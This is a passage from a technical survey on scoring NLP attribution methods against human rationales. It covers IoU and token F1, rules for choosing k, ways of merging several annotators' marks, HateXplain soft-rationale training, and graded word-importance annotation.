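| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

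Method B scores much higher than Method A at k = 2 and the same at every other k. Both methods rank a marked word first, but Method B ranks the other marked word second, while Method A ranks it third. Beyond k = 3, adding words only lowers precision, and it does so equally for both methods.

On a single text, token F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always put methods in the same order. When scores are averaged over several texts, the orders can differ. For example, a method with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two texts has the same average IoU as a method that scores 1 on one text and 0 on the other, but the first method's average F1 is 0.67 and the second's is 0.50.

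### Matching whole passages

ERASER also compares passages. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too strict, because one extra token prevents a match even though it usually doesn't change the meaning. They count a selected passage as matched if its IoU with a marked passage is more than 0.5, then calculate F1 from these matches.

This rule is still strict for short marked passages. If the annotator marked one word and the method selects that word and its neighbor, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the passage does not match. This must happen often in e-SNLI, where marked passages average 1.8 tokens. The rule also gives no credit to a method that selects five scattered words in a marked thirty-word sentence.

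Passage F1 and token F1 can rank systems differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words from a film review and classifies the review using only those words. When they trained it on human rationales, it had a passage F1 of 0.124 and a token F1 of 0.285. When they trained it without the rationales, passage F1 fell to 0.012 but token F1 rose to 0.322, presumably because the model selected more scattered words.

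Studies use the name "IoU-F1" for at least four different measures. Method B's top four words in the invented review form three passages ("superb cast", "moving" and "film"), and their score depends on which measure is used.

| Definition of "IoU-F1" | Score |
|---|---|
| F1 over passages with an IoU above 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Plain IoU of the two sets of tokens | 0.50 |
| F1 from the average best IoU of each passage | 0.60 |
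| 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is token F1 | 0.67 |

ERASER and *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) use the definition in the top row. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* uses this name for plain IoU, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses it for the average of best overlaps. Muscato and colleagues list the last version alongside token F1, although the two formulas are equivalent for any one text.

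### Rules for choosing k

The next table applies common rules to the invented review. The three annotators marked two words on average, so the average human length is 2.

| Rule | Words selected: A | Words selected: B | Token F1: A | Token F1: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human length | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score above 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score above 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
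| Score at or above the median | 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Local peaks | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

#### Average human length

DeYoung and colleagues set k, the number of top-scoring tokens, to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They used this rule to decide how many tokens to delete in faithfulness tests. To compare continuous scores with human annotations, they used AUPRC. Later studies adopted the rule to measure agreement with human annotations.

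Comparing the same number of top-scoring tokens, k, for every text in a dataset limits the score of even a perfect ranking. If annotators marked m tokens in a text, the highest possible token F1 is 2 × min(k, m) / (k + m). e-SNLI annotators marked about 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With k = 4, a perfect method can score at most 0.40 on a text with one marked word and 0.73 on a text with seven.

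The average also depends on how a study counts highlighted tokens. Mathew and colleagues used the top 5 tokens for HateXplain, where the average post has about 5.5 highlighted tokens. Mihaila applied the same rule to the same dataset and got 9. The difference may come from how each study combined the annotators' marks or split words into pieces. On a post with five marked tokens, a perfect method can reach an F1 score of only 0.71 when k = 9.

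Mihaila's k was far too large for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The rule gave k = 15 on the training data, which a language model had annotated, while people annotated the test data. With this k, the established attribution methods had a recall of 0.88 to 1.00 but a precision of only about 0.2. One method had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.216, so the test sentences had at most 0.216 × 15 = 3.2 marked words on average.

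The methods selected so many words that their results could hardly differ. All their F1 scores fell between 0.32 and 0.36, about what a method would get by selecting every word. Instead of using this k, Mihaila's own ExpNet selected words with a score above 0.5 and reached an F1 of 0.468 (precision 0.349, recall 0.707). Part of that lead comes from selecting a more suitable number of words. On AUROC, which needs no cut-off, some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet on both CoLA and HateXplain.

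#### Fixed numbers and thresholds

Kamp and colleagues list earlier studies that set k to 1 or 2, 5, 6 or 10, or to a quarter of the average text length. A small fixed number suits a test with one or two known cues, but on ordinary text it can separate two words with nearly equal scores or include a word with a score near zero.

A score threshold avoids both problems, but its effect depends on text length because scores that add up to 1 are smaller in long texts. A threshold of 0.1 may select several tokens from a 20-token text and none from a 200-token text.

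*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* uses each text's median score as the threshold, so it normally selects half of the tokens, which is too many when annotations are sparse. The average HateXplain post has about 5.5 of its 23.4 tokens marked, so even a perfect ranking would have an IoU of only about 0.47. The study's averages of 0.26 to 0.34 for Integrated Gradients look better when compared with that limit instead of 1.

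The median rule also has a flaw in this study, which replaces negative scores with zero before calculating the median. If more than half of the tokens have zero or negative scores, the median is zero and every token passes the threshold. Selecting the whole post would give an IoU of about 0.23 on the same figures, which equals the study's lowest overall average, the one for SHAP explanations of BERT.

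#### Using the mask or the model

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports one set of scores with k, the number of top-scoring tokens compared, equal to the number of marked tokens in each text. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and a perfect ranking always scores 1, so this is the fairest cut-off for comparing rankings. It is less useful for judging explanations in practice, because nobody knows how many tokens should be selected in a new text.

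The same paper also averages F1 over 19 selection sizes, so no single cut-off decides the result. But averaging can hide real differences. In the invented review, Method B's top two words are exactly the marked ones and Method A's are not, yet their averages over all ten values of k are close, at 0.57 for B and 0.52 for A.

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses the model's output to choose k, the number of top-scoring tokens to select. It masks the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a preset maximum, and keeps the k that changes the output most. This requires no human annotation. But if an evaluator then compares the selected tokens with an annotator's marks, a low score may mean only that the model relies on more or fewer words than the annotator marked.

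### Local peaks

Kamp and colleagues studied the effect of k and proposed a rule that sets k separately for each text and method. They used e-SNLI, with three annotators per text, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ten times from different random starting points. They kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. That model had an F1 of 0.89 on the task itself.

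They compared six method variants: LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input embeddings. The Integrated Gradients formula given earlier already includes such a multiplication, so their plain version of Integrated Gradients appears to be the averaged gradient alone, and its results may not apply to the usual method.

#### Agreement at k

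To compare several methods, Kamp and colleagues give each token a relevance r, the share of methods that have it among their top k. Agreement at k is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selected:

agreement@k = Σ r(t) / (number of tokens with r(t) > 0)

For two methods, agreement equals (1 + IoU) / 2, so it runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Methods A and B share one word at k = 2, which gives an IoU of 0.33 and an agreement of 0.67. An agreement that looks moderately high can therefore mean little overlap. For example, an agreement of 0.61 corresponds to an IoU of only 0.22.

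With fixed k, LIME and SHAP agreed most with each other, especially when k was small. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient × input agreed least. LIME and SHAP also agreed most with people, and agreement with people generally rose as k increased.

Some of that rise is automatic, because any two selections become identical once k reaches the length of the text. Two random selections from 21 tokens have an expected agreement of about 0.56 at k = 4 and 0.66 at k = 10. Kamp and colleagues point out this bias, which also makes methods agree more on short sentences than on long ones.

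The random tie-breaking described earlier also affects the comparison with people. In the invented review, the annotators marked only "superb", "moving" and "save", so at k = 4 the fourth "human" word is a random choice among the other seven. Method A's top four are the three marked words and "script", so its agreement is 1.00 if the random word is "script" and 0.80 otherwise.

#### The peak rule

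The rule takes the scores in sentence order and selects a token if its score is higher than those of both neighbors and above the average for the text. Several high scores in a row count as one signal, represented by the highest. In the invented review, the rule selects "superb", "moving" and "save" for Method A. For Method B it selects "superb" and "moving", and it would also select the last word, "film", if that word needed only one lower-scoring neighbor.

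The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens per text for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while people marked about 4. For gradient × input, the rule gave agreement with other methods that was 0.10 higher than a fixed k = 1, but only 0.02 higher than k = 4 and 0.01 higher than k = 5. For Integrated Gradients, the gains were between 0.00 and 0.04. Neither variant improved on a fixed k above 5.

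These gains are in agreement between attribution methods, so they do not show that the peaks match the words people marked. Kamp and colleagues suggest that, when no annotations exist, the rule can estimate how many words people would mark. However, 7.3 is not very close to 4, and even a close match in number would not show that the rule selects the same words.

The rule also cannot select two adjacent words, but people often mark phrases. In an eight-word phrase, it can select at most four words. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not reflect how people group words.

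In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested whether the gains exceed chance by shuffling each method's scores among the tokens of a text and measuring how well the method agreed with its own shuffled copy. They also tried a revised rule requiring a peak to exceed the average of only the positive scores, because negative scores lower the ordinary average and let minor peaks through.

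| Method | Original rule: tokens selected | Agreement with shuffled copy | Agreement with other methods | Revised rule: tokens selected | Agreement with shuffled copy | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 | 3.3 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.81 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.81 |
| Gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 |
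| Gradient × input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.57–0.65 |

Under the original rule, Integrated Gradients agreed more with random rearrangements of its own scores than with any other method. Much of its apparent improvement in 2023 could therefore have come from selecting more tokens. The revised rule removes this anomaly, but Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still barely exceed chance.

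#### Comparing phrases instead of tokens

The follow-up also compared methods by phrase. A parser divided each sentence into short phrases, and a phrase counted as selected if it contained at least one selected token. Average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69, while the chance level rose only from 0.54 to 0.57, so some disagreements between methods are about which word in a phrase to select. When the plain gradient selected the noun in a noun phrase such as "the ships", gradient × input selected "the" about half the time.

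This could make comparisons with human annotations less strict, but Kamp and colleagues found that replacing a fixed k with the peak rule hardly changed phrase-level agreement with people. Punctuation may also lower some methods' agreement. About 10% of the top four tokens from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were punctuation marks. The 2023 study had scored these as 0 in the human annotations because annotators could not mark them.

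### Top-k and thresholds on hate speech

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested two cut-off rules on both HateXplain and BullySent, a collection of about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. They trained a separate classifier for each of four attribution methods, penalizing it when that method's scores differed from the human rationales. They then selected either the 3 to 25 highest-scoring words (at most 10 for LIME) or all words scoring above a threshold between 0.001 and 0.5. The human reference contained every word that any annotator had marked.

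| Dataset | Method | IoU, top-k | IoU, threshold | Token F1, top-k | Token F1, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | LIME | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| HateXplain | Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| HateXplain | Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| HateXplain | Attention | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| BullySent | LIME | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BullySent | Integrated Gradients | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
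| BullySent | Gradient × input | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| BullySent | Attention | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

On BullySent, the cut-off rule determines whether LIME is the best method by IoU. With top-k, LIME scores 0.27, almost twice the next method's score. With a threshold, it drops to 0.11, just behind Integrated Gradients and attention. By token F1, LIME stays first under both rules, but its lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.22 with top-k to 0.12 with a threshold.

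LIME's IoU and token F1 scores are hard to reconcile, however. If both are averaged over the same selections, an average IoU of 0.11 limits the average token F1 to at most 2 × 0.11 / 1.11 = 0.20, but the table lists 0.34. Several other rows also exceed the limit set by their IoU. The two columns probably use different cut-offs or averaging methods, so the threshold rule alone may not explain LIME's drop in IoU.

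Qureshi and colleagues also write in their appendix that attention had the highest IoU on both datasets under both rules, but their BullySent results contradict this. The HateXplain results are more consistent, with attention first and LIME last under both rules and both measures. But even on HateXplain, each method explains a classifier trained to suit it, so the differences reflect the training as well as the attribution methods.

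## Combining several annotators into graded importance

When several people annotate the same text, counting how many of them marked each word gives more levels of importance than marked and unmarked. Most evaluations instead merge the annotations into one mask. The merging rule can change which attribution method scores better on the same annotations.

### Merging rules

The intersection keeps only the words that every annotator marked, and the union keeps every word that anyone marked. A majority mask lies between them. The vote share is the fraction of annotators who marked a word, so it is a score rather than a mask. In the invented review, these rules give the following results.

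| Rule | superb | moving | save | Other seven words | Ordered pairs | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| Vote share | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 24 | 23 | 20 |

Method B wins only under the majority rule. Both the strictest rule and the loosest one favor Method A.

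An intersection can easily be empty. *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification* (Tsukamoto and Li, 2026) gives an example in which one annotator marks the first word of a text, another marks the first three, and another marks the third and the sixth. No word has all three marks, so average precision is undefined for this text. A union can be too large, since one careless annotator can add any number of words to it. As more people annotate a text, intersections tend to shrink and unions tend to grow, so both are hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of annotators. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) prepared both a union version and an intersection version of the same hate speech dataset.

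The term "majority" can also be misleading. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* includes a word in its majority mask if at least half of the people who gave a rationale marked it. If only two people gave one, a single mark is enough, and the majority mask is the same as the union.

The rule can also affect the length of a method's explanation. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) merges annotations by majority vote, then takes as many of the model's top-scoring words as there are words in the merged mask. In the invented review, that would be two words under majority vote and three under union.

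All of these rules treat annotators as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene algorithm estimates each annotator's reliability together with the correct answers, and gives reliable annotators more weight. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), a study of advice in online forums, the algorithm's labels agreed with expert labels better than majority-vote labels did. That comparison used labels for whole sentences. The algorithm also assumes that each item has one correct answer, so it rates an annotator who often disagrees with the others as unreliable, whether the cause is carelessness or a different but reasonable reading.

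### What vote shares add

Ranking the words by vote share puts "superb" first, "moving" second and "save" third, ahead of the other seven words. This orders 24 of the 45 pairs, compared with 16 for the majority mask. The seven words with no votes can still come in any order, so 7! = 5,040 full rankings remain possible, down from 80,640 with the majority mask.

Method A gets 23 of the 24 pairs right. Its only mistake is ranking "save" above "moving". Method B gets 20 right, because it ranks "moving" above "superb" and puts "film", "cast" and "script" above "save".

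Each of these five mistakes depends on one annotator's mark. Vote shares rank one word above another if more annotators marked it. "Moving" ranks above "save" only because annotator 1 marked "moving" but not "save", since annotator 2 marked both and annotator 3 marked neither. If annotator 1 had marked "save" too, the two words would be tied and Method A would have made no mistakes.

An evaluator can account for this by weighting each pair by the difference in votes, so that ranking "superb" above "the" counts three times as much as ranking "moving" above "save". The total weight is 46, of which Method A gets 45 and Method B gets 42.

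With three annotators, a word's vote share can take only four values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1). Giving ten words ten different vote shares requires at least nine annotators, and those nine would have to mark half of the words on average. In a long text, people usually mark far fewer than half, so adding annotators mainly separates the words near the top of the ranking.

### Number of votes and degree of importance

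A word's vote share measures how many annotators chose it, not how important each of them thinks it is. Whether the two match depends on why the annotators chose different words.

Suppose all annotators agree on the order of importance but differ in how much they mark. A strict annotator marks only the top word and a generous one marks the top three, so the shorter selection always lies inside the longer one. Vote shares then never contradict the agreed order, although they may leave ties. The invented annotators fit this pattern, because annotator 3's word is among annotator 1's, and annotator 1's words are among annotator 2's. Real annotators also differ in how much they mark, as the two students who annotated film reviews for Zaidan and colleagues did.

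But vote shares can fail to reflect differences in importance even when annotators agree completely. If all three considered "superb" decisive and "moving" barely worth marking, but marked both, both words would get a share of 1. When annotators disagree, a word that everyone marks as slightly relevant gets more votes than one that only a single annotator marks, even if that annotator considers it decisive.

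Three votes are also a very small sample. Suppose 60% of people would mark one word and 40% would mark another, and that they decide about each word independently. Three randomly chosen annotators would give the first word more votes than the second only 54% of the time, the same number 28% of the time, and fewer 18% of the time. Averaging over many texts reduces this noise in a method's overall score, but the ranking of words within any one text remains unreliable.

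### HateXplain

HateXplain is one of the few widely used datasets with several word-level rationales per text. Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. For 919 posts, all three chose different labels. If a post's majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted words that could justify that label.

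Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same people label and highlight each post, but this was not always possible. Some highlights therefore come from people justifying a label that someone else chose.

Agreement on the rationales is moderate. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's α of 0.49. Like Cohen's κ, this measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it also works with more than two annotators:

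α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The invented annotators have an α of 0.60, so they agree somewhat better than the real ones.

Other figures for the same dataset are harder to reconcile. Mathew and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.54 between two annotators' marks, while Muscato and colleagues report 0.35, possibly because the averages cover different posts. Mathew and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.36 for random marks, made by drawing five words at a time. But in a post of average length, two such draws would be expected to overlap by only about 0.13. The gap between 0.54 and 0.36 is therefore a doubtful measure of how far the annotators exceeded chance.

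Vote shares add little to the order of words in a typical post. Suppose a post has 23 tokens, and five of them were marked by at least one annotator. The union of the annotations ranks those five above the other 18, which orders 5 × 18 = 90 of the 253 pairs. With three annotators, vote shares can spread the five marked tokens over three levels, which orders at most eight more pairs, for a total of 98, or 39%.

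#### Votes for different labels

Muscato and colleagues show the annotations for a post that attacks liberals over immigration. Two annotators called the post hateful and one called it merely offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". The annotator who chose "offensive" was the only one to mark "idiot", "culture" and "refugees", and the only one to leave out "illegal".

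The vote share for "idiot" is ⅓. But because "idiot" is an ordinary insult, it may be a strong reason to call the post offensive and a weak reason to call it hateful. Its low vote share would then reflect how few annotators chose "offensive", and the word may still be important to that label. Evaluators could avoid this by counting only the marks of annotators who chose the label being explained, but that would leave only two annotators for "hateful" and one for "offensive".

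#### The temperature-scaled softmax

HateXplain's own merging rule turns vote shares into targets for training a model's attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so Mathew and colleagues apply a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive numbers with a sum of 1. With vote share vᵢ for word i and a temperature T, the usual form is

gᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T).

The temperature controls how strongly the targets concentrate on words with many votes. In the invented review, it has the following effect.

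| Temperature | superb | moving | save | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

At a temperature of 1, the seven words that nobody marked receive more than half of the total. Mathew and colleagues introduced the temperature because marked and unmarked words can otherwise have very similar targets. They tuned it on validation data.

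Changing the temperature keeps the words in the same order but changes the ratios between their targets. With the same annotator marks, the target for "superb" is 1.4 times that for "moving" at a temperature of 1 and 5.3 times at 0.2. These ratios therefore don't measure how much more important people consider one word than another. For normal posts, which have no rationales, every word gets the same target.

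### Training on soft rationales and scoring against them

A soft rationale gives each token a graded value, such as the share of annotators who marked it. Researchers mostly use soft rationales for training, and they can still score the trained model against a binary mask. A higher score then shows that soft training helped the model match the mask, but not that the model's attention follows the number of votes.

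Even the effect on training is uncertain. When Mathew and colleagues trained two models' attention towards their softmax targets, AUPRC rose from 0.643 to 0.841 for a recurrent network but fell from 0.778 to 0.626 for BERT.

Two later studies trained BERT on HateXplain with different merging rules. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu, 2022) compared the average, the intersection and the union. Tsukamoto and Li compared the same three rules and the majority. The table shows the resulting AUPRC.

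| Study | Average | Intersection | Majority | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | 0.626 | – | – | – |
| Mehra and colleagues | 0.868 | 0.819 | – | 0.858 |
| Tsukamoto and Li | 0.664 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.873 |

Mehra and colleagues describe massive improvements in explainability from changing the merging rule, but they compare their results with the published score of 0.626. Their own model trained on averaged marks scored 0.868, higher than either alternative. Tsukamoto and Li, who ran each version only once, again found a low score for the average, though it gave the best classification accuracy.

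Training on averaged marks thus produced scores from 0.626 to 0.868, a wider range than either study found between merging rules. Some unreported difference in the code or settings may matter more than the rule. The union beats the intersection more consistently, but this could partly reflect the reference used for scoring. A model trained to highlight every word that anyone marked has an advantage if the reference includes such words.

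AUPRC needs a reference of 0s and 1s, because precision and recall require each word to be either relevant or not. To score against vote shares, an evaluator can convert them to 0s and 1s at each possible cut-off and average the resulting scores. In the invented review, the three cut-offs reproduce the three annotators' masks, so Method A again scores higher, with a mean AP of 0.94 against 0.78. Counting correctly ordered pairs, as above, requires no cut-offs.

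### Hard, union, random and soft rationales

Muscato and colleagues made the most systematic comparison so far, using HateXplain and HateBRXplain. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, each annotated by two experts, whose rationales agree better than those in HateXplain (α = 0.62). Two annotators can produce only three vote shares (0, 0.5 and 1), and a word marked by one of the two has no majority for or against it.

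They used two training methods. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains a model to classify posts while matching its attention to the rationale. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) trains a model first to fill in hidden parts of the rationale, then to classify. "Hard" rationales are majority masks, and "random" ones contain randomly sampled words. For soft rationales, the table shows the version with the highest AUPRC.

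| Dataset | Method | Rationale | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | SRA | Hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| HateXplain | SRA | Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| HateXplain | SRA | Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain | SRA | Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateXplain | MRP | Hard | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| HateXplain | MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
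| HateXplain | MRP | Soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Hard | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Random | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | Soft | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP | Hard | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP | Union | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP | Soft | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

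Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales do better on both hard and soft measures. Their results for agreement with people only partly support this. Soft rationales raised SRA's AUPRC on HateXplain from 0.753 to 0.798 but lowered AUPRC in the other three comparisons. The largest drop, from 0.745 to 0.435, was for MRP on HateXplain. On HateBRXplain, SRA did best with hard rationales on all three measures.

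The large changes for MRP may not come from the rationales. The hard results on HateXplain are identical to those in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, while the union and soft results come from new runs. The hard version has a token F1 of 0.504 but an IoU-F1 of only 0.141. Muscato and colleagues' formula for IoU-F1 is equivalent to token F1 for any one text, so the 0.141 probably comes from the stricter matching of whole passages. If so, the rise in IoU-F1 to 0.498 mostly reflects a change of measure.

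The soft versions also used soft labels, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. It is also unclear which reference the AUPRC scores use, because the main text describes words as either in the rationale or not, while the appendix describes a continuous reference based on agreement between annotators.

SRA got its best IoU-F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, with random rationales. These rationales contain no information about what people chose, unless they were sampled only from words that someone had marked. This is a good reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths in this column. On HateBRXplain, random rationales did much worse than hard ones.

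### Differences between groups

An average over posts or annotators can hide differences between groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* divides HateXplain posts by the community they target. With BERT and Integrated Gradients, mean AUPRC was 0.52 over all posts, 0.58 for posts about women, and 0.47 for posts about refugees. The gap between those two groups is 0.11, although the study's summary gives it as 0.08.

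The ranking of groups depends on the attribution method. With SHAP, posts about refugees had the third-highest score of eight groups (0.43), and posts about Jewish people had the lowest (0.37). The SHAP results cover far fewer posts, so they are noisier. Differences in chance level may also explain part of any gap.

The study tested whether changing how RoBERTa was trained would narrow the gap in agreement. Training on human rationales improved average agreement with people but reduced the gap only from 0.058 to 0.052. Training the network to hide which community a post targets reduced it to 0.036, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.030.

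These groups are the targets of the posts, whereas *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compares groups of annotators. Its analysis includes 744 people in six groups, defined by age (young or old) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). One member of each group annotated each text. The texts came from two sentiment datasets and CoS-E. Annotators chose the label themselves before marking the words that supported it.

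To separate disagreement about reasons from disagreement about labels, Jakobsen and colleagues analyzed only the 522 texts on which all six annotators chose the same label. The demographic groups still marked different words. In the sentiment datasets, young Black annotators agreed least with the others. Attributions from 16 language models generally matched the words marked by older and white annotators best, though the differences on CoS-E were small.

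With a gradient-based attribution method, the best and worst groups differed by an average of 0.054 in token F1. The average score was only 0.29, about what random selection would achieve, since annotators marked roughly 30% of the words and the evaluators selected a similar share. A group that marks more words also gets a higher score by chance. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models' reasoning is closer to one group's than another's, but the annotators' disagreement is still a problem for anyone who merges their marks.

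Suppose a benchmark has six annotators per text, one from each group, and members of one group regularly mark a word that the others ignore. A majority mask always omits the word. A graded reference keeps it, but because its vote share is only 1/6, ranks it below almost every other marked word, however important that group considers it. An evaluator can detect this only if the dataset includes each annotator's original marks and records who made them.

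## Asking people or language models for scores and ranks

Vote shares show how many annotators chose a word, but no annotator has to judge how important it is. Evaluators can instead ask people to score or rank the words, infer importance from reading times, or have a language model do the annotation. All of these methods distinguish more levels of importance than a mask does, but their costs differ widely.

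### A score for every word

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018), in *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts*, had two annotators give every word in transcripts of telephone conversations a score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05. They wanted to evaluate automatic captions for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, where an error does more harm if the message depends on the wrong word. Annotators first considered what a speaker's turn meant. For each word, they then imagined a blank in its place and judged how much harder the message would be to understand. A rubric described three bands:

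- From 0 to just under 0.3, a reader can easily do without the word.
- From 0.3 to just under 0.6, leaving it out removes some important details.
- From 0.6 to 1, leaving it out changes the message significantly.

The scale has 21 values, so one annotator could give each of the ten words in the invented review a different score, which would order all 45 pairs. But the rubric gives no guidance on how a word at 0.65 differs from one at 0.70.

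Both annotators scored about 3,100 of the more than 25,000 tokens in the corpus. Their concordance correlation was 0.89, calculated as

ρc = 2ρ sₓ sᵧ / ((x̄ − ȳ)² + sₓ² + sᵧ²),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation, x̄ and ȳ are the annotators' mean scores, and sₓ and sᵧ are the standard deviations. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one annotator consistently gives higher scores than the other.

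A value of 0.89 still allows sizeable differences between the annotators' scores. If both annotators have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.3, their scores for a word typically differ by about 0.14, or nearly three steps on the scale. The coefficient also covers all tokens together, so much of it may come from the easy distinction between filler words and content words. It does not show that the annotators would rank the content words of one sentence in the same order.

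For attribution, the larger problem is that the scores measure importance to the meaning of an utterance, not to a classifier's label. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", replacing "movie" with a blank would make the sentence harder to understand, but the sentiment would still be negative. A sentiment classifier could therefore reasonably give "movie" no weight, and its attributions would then differ from such scores.

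An evaluator could keep the scale but ask how much less confident the annotator would be in the label without the word. Chiang and Lee's strictest instruction defined importance this way for masks. But considering one word at a time undervalues redundant evidence, so "superb" and "moving" could both get low scores in the invented review.

Scoring every word is also laborious. In the film reviews that Atanasova and colleagues used, it would take about 15 times as many entries as marking did.

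### Ten annotators per text

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, kept the simpler task of selecting words but used more annotators. Ten crowd workers each selected the words that best represented a text's label. Their combined selections formed a "multi-layer mask" with a score between 0 and 1 for each word. If each score is the share of workers who selected the word, it can take only eleven values. The collection includes 200 film reviews and 200 newsgroup posts about medicine or electronics.

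Workers earned 40 cents for 12 items, two of which were attention checks, so ten annotations of one text cost only about 40 cents and 200 reviews cost about 80 dollars, before any platform fees. However, Mohseni and colleagues set the pay to average ten dollars an hour, which implies about 12 seconds per item. Texts may have taken longer than images, which had the same rate, but ERASER's annotators needed about five minutes for a film review, so many of the crowd workers probably skimmed.

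Mohseni and colleagues tested their approach only on images. They took 100 pictures of cats and dogs and used Grad-CAM, an attribution method for image classifiers, to map the important areas of each. They scored each map as 1 minus its mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between the map and the reference. They also had 200 people rate how good the maps were as explanations. These ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores against the multi-layer masks and at 0.268 with scores against plain outlines of the animals.

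This suggests that a graded reference is closer to what people look for in an explanation. But the two references also differed in content, because annotators favored faces while the outlines covered the whole animal. A majority mask from the same ten annotators would have better tested whether the grading itself helped.

Mean absolute error is also a poor choice when annotators mark few words, because an explanation that gives every word a score of 0 still does well. In the invented review, this all-zero explanation has an error of only 0.20 against the three annotators' vote shares, so its accuracy (one minus the error) is 0.80. With each method's highest score scaled to 1, Method A gets 0.90 and Method B gets 0.83. In the typical film review, with 82 of 774 tokens marked, the all-zero explanation would get at least 0.89.

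### Ranked lists

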